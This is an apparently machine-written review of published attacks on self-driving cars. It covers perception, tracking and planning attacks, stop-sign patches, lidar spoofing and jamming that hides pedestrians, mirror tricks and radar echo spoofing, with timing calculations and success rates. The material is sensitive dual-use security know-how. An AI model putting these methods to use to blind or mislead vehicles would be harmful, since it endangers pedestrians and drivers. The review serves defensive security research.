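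Wan and others, who wrote the paper, built a fuzzer called PlanFuzz. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software large numbers of varied inputs to find failures. It must be able to recognise a failure, which is easy when a program crashes but difficult when a car merely stops. PlanFuzz therefore checks the planner against rules that any sensible decision should satisfy. For example, a car shouldn't give up a manoeuvre because of an object that leaves it plenty of room. PlanFuzz also estimates how close each test came to breaking a rule and concentrates on the most promising cases.

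PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planning programs from open-source driving systems. In each case, harmless-looking objects could make the car stop or abandon a manoeuvre for no good reason. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note in their survey that this attack depends on the scene. The expected result is braking. A stationary car can block a junction or an ambulance, and an attacker who could stop many robotaxis would cause real disruption, but the direct risk of injury is smaller than when a car leaves the road.

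### Accurate perception and a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, asked whether a planner could cause a crash even when perception was working very well. They treated this as an optimisation problem, much like the search for an altered image, but with the description of the scene in place of the pixels:

maximise m(perceived scene, true scene) subject to r(drive) < 0

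Here m is a standard score for perception quality, which equals 1 when the description of the road is perfect, and r falls below zero if the car breaks a driving rule, for instance by hitting another vehicle. The aim is to find the most accurate description that still makes the car crash.

The search starts by deleting one vehicle from the planner's input for the entire drive and checking whether the car then hits it. If so, the search shortens the deletion until it is just long enough to cause the collision. It then makes random changes that restore some of the missing detections and add small errors in position and angle. It keeps a change only if the perception score improves and the car still crashes. The method needs no access to the planner's internal workings.

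Sadeghi and colleagues tried this on two planners in five simulated situations. They first adjusted the system until it drove without a collision through 100 random samples of typical perception errors in each situation. The search still found failures in all five. In the most striking failure, a car turning left across oncoming traffic crashed even though perception had a score of 0.98. It had missed a vehicle once and detected vehicles correctly 389 times, with an average position error of six centimetres. In most of the failures, perception scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real recordings.

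The car was less vulnerable when it only had to follow another vehicle in its lane, where even the best search needed 63 missed detections out of 473. The planner had more time to recover and needed to adjust only its speed.

Sadeghi and colleagues then made small random changes to the crash-inducing inputs. The share that still caused a failure fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. This means the dangerous inputs are isolated and most inputs close to them are safe, so a natural error is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. However, each dangerous sequence looked fairly probable under the researchers' statistical model of detector errors. Because they couldn't calculate the total probability of all such sequences, they couldn't show whether it was above or below an acceptable level.

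The experiment changed the planner's input directly, but an attacker with a sticker or a laser would have the much harder task of making perception produce a particular series of errors, accurate to a few centimetres, while the car was moving. Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim that anyone can do this. They also noticed that some of the sequences worked by causing errors in the object tracker, which sat between the detector and the planner in their test, so those failures belong partly to the tracker.

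### Whether these modules are sturdier or less tested

In the experiments on these modules, deliberately chosen errors were far more harmful than random ones. FusionRipper usually defeated Apollo's filter, which random false positions almost never did. A carefully placed laser attack moved the position estimate from lidar matching by more than a lane's width, while random interference hardly affected it. In Sadeghi and colleagues' simulator, a directed search found crashes in every situation after a hundred random samples of perception error had caused none.

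Deep networks for perception behave in much the same way, so good results in normal driving and a short list of published attacks don't show that localisation, prediction and planning are secure. This evidence suggests only that they have been tested less than perception.

Localisation is a partial exception, because good engineering helps protect it. With clean sensor data, even an exhaustive search couldn't move Apollo's position estimate by more than a few centimetres. Two other filters that Shen, Won and colleagues tried were much less accurate, with errors of one to two metres in normal use, and random false positions sent the vehicle off the road in more than 95% of attempts. More accurate position filters therefore seem harder to attack, whereas accurate image classifiers can still be fooled, as the stickers on stop signs showed.

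Most of what researchers know about attacks on fused localisation comes from Apollo, which also limits how far anyone can generalise. Shen, Won and colleagues could find only one filter of commercial quality open to public study, Apollo's, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied the same one five years later. Other companies may have added the obvious checks, such as comparing the estimated position with the lane lines in the camera image, and they may also have weaknesses that Apollo lacks.

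The case for equal attention is strongest for localisation. Its inputs are exposed to attackers, a wrong position can steer the car off the road even when every obstacle detector works correctly, and attacks have succeeded against a serious target. The case for prediction is weaker, because most of the results measure errors in the forecast and only a few measure what the car then did. For planning, the known flaws mostly make a car stop, and inputs that make it crash are very difficult to produce from outside. Developers are best placed to look for those inputs, because they can feed a planner any scene they like.

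## Whether fooling perception changes how the car drives

Perception mistakes often don't affect the steering or brakes, although the argument that perception is the weak point assumes they do. A detector processes the road many times a second, and later modules act on the accumulated result, so a mistake must last long enough and occur at the right distance to change what the car does. Many published attacks on road signs fail for this reason, in simulation and probably on production cars too. Attacks designed to account for the rest of the system are much more successful.

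### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. Its detector can recognise the sign from 45 metres and processes 20 frames a second. Braking at a comfortable 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 18.4 metres to stop. It covers the other 26.6 metres in 2.4 seconds, so the detector processes 47 frames before braking has to start.

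Suppose also that the tracker works like the one in Shen and colleagues' test stack, which creates a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after 40 consecutive misses, and that an attacker has altered the sign so that the detector misses it with probability p in each frame, independently of the other frames.

If the sign already has a track at 45 metres, the attacker needs 40 consecutive misses within the 47 frames. That run can start at the first frame or straight after a detection in one of the first seven frames, so its probability is:

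p⁴⁰ × [1 + 7 × (1 − p)]

With p = 0.9, the result is 2.5%. But if the sign has no track yet, the attacker only has to prevent four detections in a row, which is far easier.

| Share of frames in which the detector misses the sign | Chance of success if the sign has a track at 45 m | Chance of success if it has no track at 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost zero | 19% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 94% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 99.6% |
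| 95% | 17% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 51% | almost 100% |

An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames can therefore be nearly useless or nearly certain to work, depending on whether the detector found the sign earlier. In practice, misses aren't independent between frames but cluster at particular distances and angles, so a pattern with a modest average miss rate can still hide the sign for many consecutive frames along one stretch of road.

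Feedback also matters, because the car's response changes what its sensors measure next. A car that has started to brake approaches the sign more slowly, which gives the detector more frames per metre and more chances to recover. In lane keeping, a brief steering error leaves the car slightly off centre, and the next correct measurement brings it back, so the Dirty Road patch had to keep working as the car drifted. Feedback doesn't always help the car. The planner in Shen and colleagues' stack speeds up again if the sign's track disappears during braking.

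### The 98% estimate

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, pointed out that tracking was an obstacle to camera attacks when most research on them targeted only the detector. With the settings they took from earlier work, a tracker running at 30 frames a second deletes an object after the detector misses it for 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds. They estimated that even a 98% success rate per frame might not be enough to remove an object from the tracker's output.

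If success on each frame is independent, an attack that works on 98% of frames has a 30% chance of working on any given 60 frames in a row, and one that works on 90% has a 0.2% chance. The highest outdoor success rate that Jia and colleagues cited was 72%, against a detector in a car travelling at 30 km/h.

The 98% estimate depends heavily on how long the tracker keeps a missing object. It is reasonable for a tracker with a two-second limit, but it isn't a general threshold. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists much shorter limits for two open-source driving systems, 6 frames for Apollo and 5 for Autoware. An attack that succeeds in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of succeeding in six frames in a row.

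### Three stop-sign attacks in a simulator

Few studies of camera object detection had tested the whole driving system, and Shen and colleagues found that none of the stop-sign studies had. They used their PASS platform to run three stop-sign attacks in a simulator: ShapeShifter, Seeing Isn't Believing, and RP2, a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method aimed at detectors. The 45 scenarios combined five speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather. Light and weather couldn't affect the results for Seeing Isn't Believing, because its simulation used published failure rates.

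The attacks looked strong at the component level. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, RP2 and Seeing Isn't Believing each made the detector miss the sign in 50 consecutive frames. Yet those two attacks never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter did so in every run at 10 mph, but in none at 15 mph or above.

The distances help explain why ShapeShifter worked only at the lowest speed. At 10 mph, the car travels 8.9 metres in the two seconds the tracker takes to delete the sign, and then needs 2.9 metres to stop, so hiding the sign from about 12 metres away is enough. At 30 mph, the total is 53 metres, and ShapeShifter hid the sign in only about 71% of frames within 30 metres. It was most reliable in the last few metres, when a fast car had already begun to brake.

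A long run of misses can also fail if it comes too early, because four later detections of the sign before the braking point are enough to create a new track. This may be why the other two attacks failed even at 10 mph.

To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues compared the detector's confidence in ShapeShifter's sign on 20 real drives and in simulation. The average correlation was 0.75. This is decent support for the simulated detections, but all the drives were at 10 mph, and the comparison didn't cover braking.

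### Designing an attack around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues got a similar result in simulated drives. They filmed altered signs outdoors, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and used those rates in the simulation. The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the best hid it in 71%, but none caused a stop-sign violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

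In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop at 30 mph. The detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, where the attack mattered most.

Wang, Luo and colleagues traced the failures to two assumptions in the way researchers had calculated the patterns. Earlier methods had given equal weight to every apparent size of the sign. But the size in pixels, s, depends on the distance:

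s = focal length × real size of the sign ÷ distance

As a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the sign's image grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The camera therefore records many more frames in which the sign is small. The share of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s², so a sign appears at about 30 pixels four times as often as at about 60 pixels.

The earlier methods also put effort into hiding the sign at distances where this makes no difference, either because the car is already too close to stop in time or because the detector couldn't have found the sign anyway.

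Their own design, SysAdv, weights the sizes correctly and concentrates on the distances that matter. It raised the average violation rate from zero to about 72%, so the improvement of "around 70%" in their abstract means percentage points. Correcting only the sizes produced a rate of 20%, and choosing only the distances produced 28%. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10% to 100%, and the 10% case needed an extra adjustment to work at all.

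Higher speed made SysAdv more successful, the opposite of its effect in the PASS tests. Against the newest detector, SysAdv succeeded in 10% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 35 mph. It worked well from far away but poorly from nearby, and a faster car has to decide from farther away. ShapeShifter worked best up close, which suited a slow car.

The older attacks also succeeded more often with some other settings. In one set of tests at 35 mph with gentle braking, an unimproved attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. A patterned T-shirt from an earlier study, designed only to fool a detector, led to simulated collisions with the pedestrian wearing it in about 47% of runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The pedestrian tests added the pattern to video digitally, so they are less realistic than the tests with printed signs. Even so, they suggest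 that the older stop-sign attacks' complete failure doesn't apply to every object and tracker.

### When tracking helps the attacker

A tracker follows a false detection for the same reason it tolerates a missed one. Jia and colleagues used this in an attack they call tracker hijacking. Their pattern hides a car and makes the detector report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box with the car's existing track and calculates a sideways speed. When the attack stops, the track keeps moving in the wrong direction.

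If the track drifts far enough, the real car no longer matches it. The tracker then has to start a new track, so the real car is missing from its output for about 0.2 seconds, while the false track can last for two seconds. A parked car may appear to pull out, or a car ahead may appear to move out of the way.

In 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack needed to fool the detector for only two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. The test measured the tracker's output, not a car's movement, so it shows only that an error can get past one module. Whether missing the car ahead for 0.2 seconds causes a crash depends on the distance between the cars and their speeds.

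Another approach delays detections rather than making them wrong. Detectors limit how many boxes they pass on, which also limits how much an attacker can slow them down with false objects. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) overloads the tracker instead. Its pattern creates false objects in one region of the image and then in another, and the tracker starts new tracks for each batch. Just before the tracker would delete a batch's tracks, the pattern makes those objects reappear.

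If the detector passes on up to D boxes per frame and the tracker keeps missing objects for R frames, the number of tracks can grow to about R × D. The tracker then has to compare them with D new boxes:

R × D × D = R × D² comparisons per frame

A longer limit on missing objects protects against hidden signs but makes R larger, and with it the possible delay.

On one common combination of software and hardware, the attack increased the delay to 1.08 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for the better of two earlier attacks on the detector alone. At 30 mph, a car travels 14.5 metres in 1.08 seconds and 5.5 metres in 0.41. Ma and colleagues then added delays to Apollo in two simulated scenarios, one where another car changed lanes and one at a junction. The car crashed in 95% of the 80 runs, compared with about 30% for the earlier attacks and none without an attack.

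They calculated the pattern with full knowledge of the detector and applied it to digital images, and they say it is unclear how well the attack would work on a road. *SlowPerception* (2024) has since used a projector, and reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds in videos filmed from the viewpoint of a moving car, which is more than 33 metres of travel at 30 mph. This makes it more plausible that an attack could cause such delays outside a computer, though projected patterns depend on the lighting.

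### Tracing an error through the whole system

Testing every attack on a full system would be expensive, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues developed a way to predict by analysis where an error is likely to stop spreading. Their System Error Propagation Graph links an attack to the errors it causes and then to a physical result, such as hard braking. Each link has a condition that depends on properties of the error, including how precisely the attacker controls it, how consistently it lasts from frame to frame, and how close it is to the car.

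Their main example is the false vehicle made with laser pulses. An attacker can rarely place it close enough to cause hard braking directly, so the graph also includes a longer route that starts with a more distant false vehicle.

The detector may report this vehicle too intermittently to affect prediction directly. But the tracker fills the gaps, so the prediction module receives a continuous track that it can extend into the car's path. The extra modules make this attack more practical.

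The graph is qualitative, so it can show which conditions an attack needs but not how likely they are to all hold. Zhang, Luo and colleagues built it by hand and asked 15 specialists to check examples from papers those specialists had written or knew well. At least 90% rated each aspect correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graph represents uncertainty.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that real systems contain safeguards that a chain of research models lacks. Apollo, for instance, smooths the paths of tracked objects and may skip prediction for those that barely move. They say Apollo wouldn't predict a parked car's movement at all in the attack that places objects around it. Apollo does use the neural predictor targeted in earlier attacks, but only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

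Other errors matter only in particular situations. A car that misses a stop sign is in danger if another vehicle is crossing, and a one-second delay matters more when the gap between two vehicles is shrinking fast. An attack's effect is also hard to sustain. An earlier attack on prediction was much less effective when it had to last for six frames instead of one.

However, a small detection error can lead to a larger one later in the system. Zhang, Luo and colleagues altered a detector's output on recorded driving data so that it labelled a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction module to use. The detector reported an object in the right place throughout, so a test that counted only missed objects would have recorded no failure.

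### Traffic signs in production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was an early test of these attacks on a commercial product. It reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one production car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, even though the researchers had no access to the car's software. This showed that such an attack was possible, but a test of one car is little evidence of how common the weakness is.

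Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, published at a security conference in 2025. They tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each from a different popular brand. They reproduced three attacks that hide signs and calculated each pattern against two public detectors, in the hope that it would also fool the cars' unknown software. This made 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car.

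Only two combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between research models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three trials, but neither hid a speed-limit sign from it. One of the failed attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a possible reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars stored the sign every time and kept it until they passed the spot. An ordinary tracker keeps a missing object for only a few seconds.

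Storage of this kind makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose the car has m separate opportunities to store a sign as it approaches, and an attack has the same chance x of succeeding at each one:

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of making the car register a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, an attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one. The usual measure, which averages over all frames, would give both attacks 50%. When the researchers applied a fuller version of this formula to measurements on research detectors, the success rate of RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The rate for Seeing Isn't Believing fell less, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and its fake signs scored 87.6% by the same method.

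The results from the cars support this explanation less than the formula does. The one car that didn't store signs resisted every attack, and the only car that was fooled did store them. Some patterns may have failed because they transferred poorly and never fooled the cars' detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe storage as a potential major factor, but their test can't separate its effect from that of poor transfer.

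The tests also favoured the cars because, for safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. If a car can store a sign in one second, it has about 13 chances to do so over 30 metres at 5 mph, but fewer than three at 25 mph. By the formula, an attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would hide the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph. More attacks might therefore have succeeded at normal speed, at least among patterns that can fool the detector.

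Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems generous, because the figure includes every car from five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so the two successful attacks don't show that a car would have driven through a junction without stopping.

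## Whether lidar and radar are safer than cameras or only harder to study

Most of the evidence on whether a perception attack changes a car's driving comes from studies of cameras. Lidar and radar appear in fewer papers in most counts, possibly because they are harder to attack. Kim and Kaur consider point clouds less susceptible to adversarial attacks than images. But lidar and radar may also be studied less because attacking them usually takes equipment and skills that a sticker doesn't. Lidar is a better test of these two explanations than radar, because a few well-equipped groups have worked on it for a decade. If lidar were hard to attack, those groups should have made little progress.

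Research on attacking cameras and lidar began together. In 2015, two years before Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested attacks on both sensors in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They used cheap parts such as laser pointers and LEDs, according to *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023).

### How timing moves a lidar point

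A lidar calculates distance from the time a light pulse takes to reach a surface and return. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of the round trip adds 0.15 metres to the distance. The echo from a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's brighter pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a surface at 10 metres.

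The 2015 attack waited for the lidar's pulse and sent a copy back. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method can't create an object closer than the attacker's device. If the device is 10 metres away, the lidar's pulse takes 33 nanoseconds to reach it and the copy takes another 33 to return. Even an instant reply therefore produces a point at 10 metres, and any delay moves the point farther away.

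To create a false point at 5 metres, the attacker's device would have to send its pulse at the moment the lidar fires, before the device could detect the lidar's pulse. The attacker therefore has to predict when the lidar will fire. Researchers call this a synchronised attack, and it depends on the lidar following a regular pattern.

### From ten false points to six thousand

The first synchronised attack, in 2017, produced about ten false points. By 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues could add a few dozen, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* recounts that they found the learned detector made a simple version of the attack difficult. They therefore calculated where to put the points, much as others had calculated patterns for stickers. The attack succeeded 75% of the time. It made Baidu's Apollo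 software report an obstacle two to eight metres ahead, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

This version required full knowledge of the detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) dropped that requirement and raised the limit to 200 points. Such an attack could hold a car at a traffic light by keeping a false obstacle in front of it, though the evidence for dangerous driving came from Apollo's simulator.

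Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then improved the attacking device's optics and electronics and produced more than 6,000 points, enough to draw a recognisable car, person or line of text in the point cloud. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, describes another system, PLA-LiDAR, that could add thousands of points.

All the earlier attacks in this series and the 6,000-point demonstration used the same lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16. The lidar hadn't become weaker between 2017 and 2023, so the low point counts in the early attacks mostly reflected the limits of the researchers' equipment.

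The increase also reduced what the attacker had to know. An attacker with only a few dozen points needs a pattern that exploits a flaw in the network, but Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that this was no longer necessary with 6,000, which are enough to draw a car. Point clouds may well be harder than images to alter subtly, as Kim and Kaur suggest, but that offers little protection if the attacker can add a whole fake car.

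### Why newer lidars resist false objects

The same study also contains the best evidence that some lidars resist attack well. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine models, and an attacker could produce a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. Newer lidars have two features that interfere with this kind of attack.

Timing randomisation varies when the lidar fires. Suppose an attacker expects a pulse at time zero and sends a false one to arrive 67 nanoseconds later, to fake a point at 10 metres. If the lidar fired 50 nanoseconds early, the delay is 117 nanoseconds and the point appears at about 17.5 metres. If it fires 100 nanoseconds late, the false pulse arrives before the real one leaves. The error differs from point to point, so the wall the attacker intended becomes a scatter of points at unrelated distances.

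Pulse fingerprinting lets a lidar check whether an echo came from its own pulse. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but some lidars send pulses in pairs and vary the gap between them. The lidar can then ignore a returning pair with the wrong gap.

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on neighbouring vehicles from interfering with each other. They weren't meant as security measures, but timing randomisation defeats the synchronised attacks that researchers had spent six years improving. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues also list narrow injection angles as a limit on attacks.

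### Making real objects disappear

An attacker can also use false pulses to remove an object. Cao and others demonstrated this in 2023 with synchronised pulses that overrode the real echoes. Such an attack can move an object's points very far away or closer than the lidar's minimum range, which leaves a gap where the object was.

Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* reports that the team put its device about 15 feet from the target and removed stationary obstacles and walking pedestrians from the data. S. Hrushikesh Bhupathiraju, a member of the team who later led the stereo-camera study, said the necessary information was "usually publicly available from the manufacturer". An attacker who needs "white-box" knowledge of a lidar's timing may therefore find it in a manual, but usually can't find the parameters of a camera's detector there.

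The 2023 attack depends on predictable timing, so it doesn't work on newer lidars. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues developed an alternative, high-frequency removal (HFR), that doesn't need to predict the timing. It floods the lidar with so many pulses that false echoes replace most of the real ones. The false echoes appear at random distances, so the attacker can't use them to create a chosen shape, but the points that belonged to a car no longer form its shape. In their tests, HFR removed over 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. An older method that used a continuous beam had hidden only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds.

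Fingerprinting was much more effective against HFR than timing randomisation was, and reduced its success rate to 2.1%. The attack still worked occasionally because a dense stream of pulses sometimes contains a pair with the right gap by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, express the chance like this:

chance of passing the check = timing error the lidar tolerates ÷ interval between attack pulses

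The success rate can be at most 100%, and a rate of about 2% would mean the interval between pulses was about fifty times the tolerated error. Shorter intervals improve the odds, but they also overheat the laser and make its pulses too weak to override the real echoes. The team's adaptive version reduces this problem by firing at a high rate only while the lidar is scanning the object the attacker wants to hide.

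Indoors, the adaptive version removed 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector from one fingerprinting lidar and 100% from another. In a 60-degree sector, it removed 38% and 90%. Outdoors, with the lidar stationary, a detector from Apollo missed a parked car 12 metres away in 98% of attempts over 15 seconds.

### A pedestrian and a car at 60 km/h

Before 2025, the fastest target in a published test of a lidar attack was moving at 5 km/h, and the longest range was 15 metres. Aiming was the main obstacle, because at 100 metres a one-degree error moves the beam 1.7 metres to one side, enough to miss a sensor on a car's roof. An earlier aiming system that recognised the lidar in ordinary camera images worked at 5 metres but failed at 10.

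Sato, Suzuki and colleagues instead tracked the light that the lidar emits. A lidar has to send out laser pulses to measure anything, so it reveals its position in a way that a camera doesn't. Their roadside device tracked a car from 110 metres away at speeds up to 60 km/h on a private test road. According to the project's website, a human drove the experimental vehicle. The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane.

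They tested HFR on a newer lidar, the Livox Horizon, and the adaptive version on the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. They also reported how often each detector found the pedestrian without an attack, which allows a more careful comparison. The table converts these results into the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures with an attack are for 60 km/h, but those without one aren't broken down by speed.

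| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, unattacked | AT128, attacked | AT128, unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon result is strong because the detector never found the pedestrian beyond 30 metres, and a car at 60 km/h needs about 41 metres to stop when braking at a comfortable 3.4 metres per second squared. A tracker would have received no detections until it was too late to stop comfortably. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues put the shortest braking distance at 20 metres, excluding reaction time, and the attack still worked 96% of the time just outside that distance. It was no less effective at higher speeds.

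The result for the fingerprinting lidar is harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. The researchers attribute the attack's lower success at that range to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's pulses, which it needs to time the attack. But even without an attack, the detector was so unreliable within 40 metres that the test can't show how much the attack added at the distances where it mattered most, though the effect is clear from farther away.

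The device also created false objects when the car was moving at speed, but only in data from an older lidar with a regular firing pattern. It produced a false wall averaging about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away.

In a separate experiment, the open-source Autoware software drove a small test vehicle with the same older lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under HFR, it drove into the dummy at no more than 5 km/h. In another run, driving at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there throughout the attack.

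Autoware found obstacles in these runs by grouping nearby points, without a deep network. The attack removed the data before any detector, learned or not, could use it, so the result is another exception to the view that perception is fragile because it relies on deep learning.

No published test has yet combined high speed with software in control of the car. The two halves of the experiment make a crash under those conditions plausible, at least for lidars without fingerprinting. But the road was straight and flat, and the researchers knew the lidar's height and had to target only one lidar.

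The work also shows why few groups attempt such attacks. The device's parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory equipment and laptop that ran it cost another $11,400. The team needed exclusive use of a road and protective goggles for anyone the laser might reach. Takami Sato, who led both lidar studies, had earlier led the Dirty Road attack, which attacked cameras with a printed patch instead of a laser system.

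### What manufacturers can still do

Stronger fingerprinting is the obvious next step, but eye safety and range limit it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note that if a more complex fingerprint needs twice as many pulses, the lidar emits twice as much laser power in the same time, which may be unsafe for people's eyes. If the manufacturer keeps the total power the same, each pulse is weaker and the lidar can't measure as far.

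Detecting the attack should be easier than preventing it. HFR leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, and the researchers recommend that software check for it and respond, for instance by slowing the car. Slowing makes the car less likely to hit a hidden pedestrian, but an attacker could then use the same device to slow or stop traffic. Before publishing, the team warned companies that use lidar in highly automated cars, and acknowledged that firms such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. *From Lab to Road* (2025), a journal version, covers detection as well as the attacks.

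Recovering the hidden scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the jammed point cloud as nearly random noise, with no structure left to rebuild the scene from, and existing protections as insufficient to prevent missed pedestrians. Its defence therefore uses the full waveform, the detailed record of returning light from which a lidar calculates its points.

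Attackers can disturb a lidar with electromagnetic interference as well as with lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used this interference to disrupt the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, even though lidars go through strict tests for electromagnetic compatibility.

### Mirrors and shaped objects

Timing randomisation and fingerprinting both help to separate a lidar's own pulses from someone else's. Neither should help when the misleading echo is genuine.

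A mirror is the simplest example. Suppose one stands 10 metres from the car and reflects a lidar pulse onto a wall another 5 metres away. The pulse returns along the same path after 100 nanoseconds, and the lidar places a point 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. If the mirror reflects the pulse into empty space, no echo returns and the mirror may be missing from the point cloud. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes flat mirrors as a cheap, passive attack and says that researchers had largely ignored deliberate uses of reflective surfaces.

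*Invisible but Detected* uses mirror sheets to imitate the shadow that a solid object leaves in lidar data. Such an object blocks the lidar's pulses, so the area behind it normally has no points. The study's attack, Shadow Hack, creates an empty area without the object, with a size and position calculated to make the detector report one. In physical tests at 10 metres, it succeeded up to 100% of the time against one common detector and 98% against another. The study also proposes a check on the detector's bounding boxes that caught every attack, so this weakness may be fairly easy to fix.

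Attacks that use shaped objects are older. The 2021 survey of cyber-physical security describes an object that researchers designed for a vehicle's roof, which hid the whole vehicle from lidar detection with 80% success. The error arises in the neural network, as it does with a sticker on a stop sign.

*SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) argues that laser pulses, specially shaped objects and carefully placed ordinary objects can all produce the same false points, so an attack that works by one method may work by another. Lidar research therefore doesn't always need a laser. Khan and colleagues associate lidar attacks with interference at the sensor, but their table labels 8 of the 17 lidar studies as changing the physical scene.

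### How a false radar echo gets its distance and speed

A radar works out distance from the frequency gap between its outgoing chirp and the echo:

frequency gap = rate of rise × delay

distance = speed of light × frequency gap ÷ (2 × rate of rise)

Suppose a radar's frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond. A car 30 metres away returns an echo after 0.2 microseconds, which gives a gap of 2 megahertz between the sent and received signals. A false echo arriving 0.1 microseconds after the real one gives a gap of 3 megahertz, so the car appears to be 45 metres away. One arriving 0.1 microseconds before the real echo puts it at 15 metres. Radar therefore shares lidar's basic weakness, because its measurement depends on when a signal arrives and an attacker can supply the signal.

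Speed comes from comparing one chirp with the next. A car approaching at 10 metres per second gets 0.4 millimetres closer in 40 microseconds, which shortens the signal's round trip by 0.8 millimetres. At a typical wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, that is about a fifth of a wave cycle. The radar measures this shift in phase, the position within the cycle, and works out the speed:

speed = wavelength × phase shift in cycles ÷ (2 × time between chirps)

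If an attacker shifts the phase of each successive false echo by a fifth of a cycle, the false object appears to approach at 10 metres per second. The attacker also has to make its distance change at that speed. After half a second the object should be 5 metres closer, so the echo's delay has to shrink by 33 nanoseconds over that time. A tracker could reject a false object whose speed and distance don't match.

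The attacker also has to imitate the chirp. If the false signal's frequency rises at a different rate, the frequency gap changes throughout the chirp and the signal's energy spreads over many distances. This may raise the background noise enough to hide a weak echo, but it doesn't create a clear object. A radar that changed its chirps unpredictably would therefore be harder to deceive, for much the same reason as a lidar with random timing.

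Attackers have an advantage over radar in signal strength. A radar's signal weakens on the way to an object and again on the way back, so doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker. The attacker's signal travels only one way, so it becomes only 4 times weaker. At long range, a small transmitter can easily overpower the echo from a car.

### What radar attacks have achieved

In an early attack on a real car, Yan and others jammed and spoofed the radar and ultrasonic parking sensors of a Tesla Model S and blinded its cameras, as *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework* describes.

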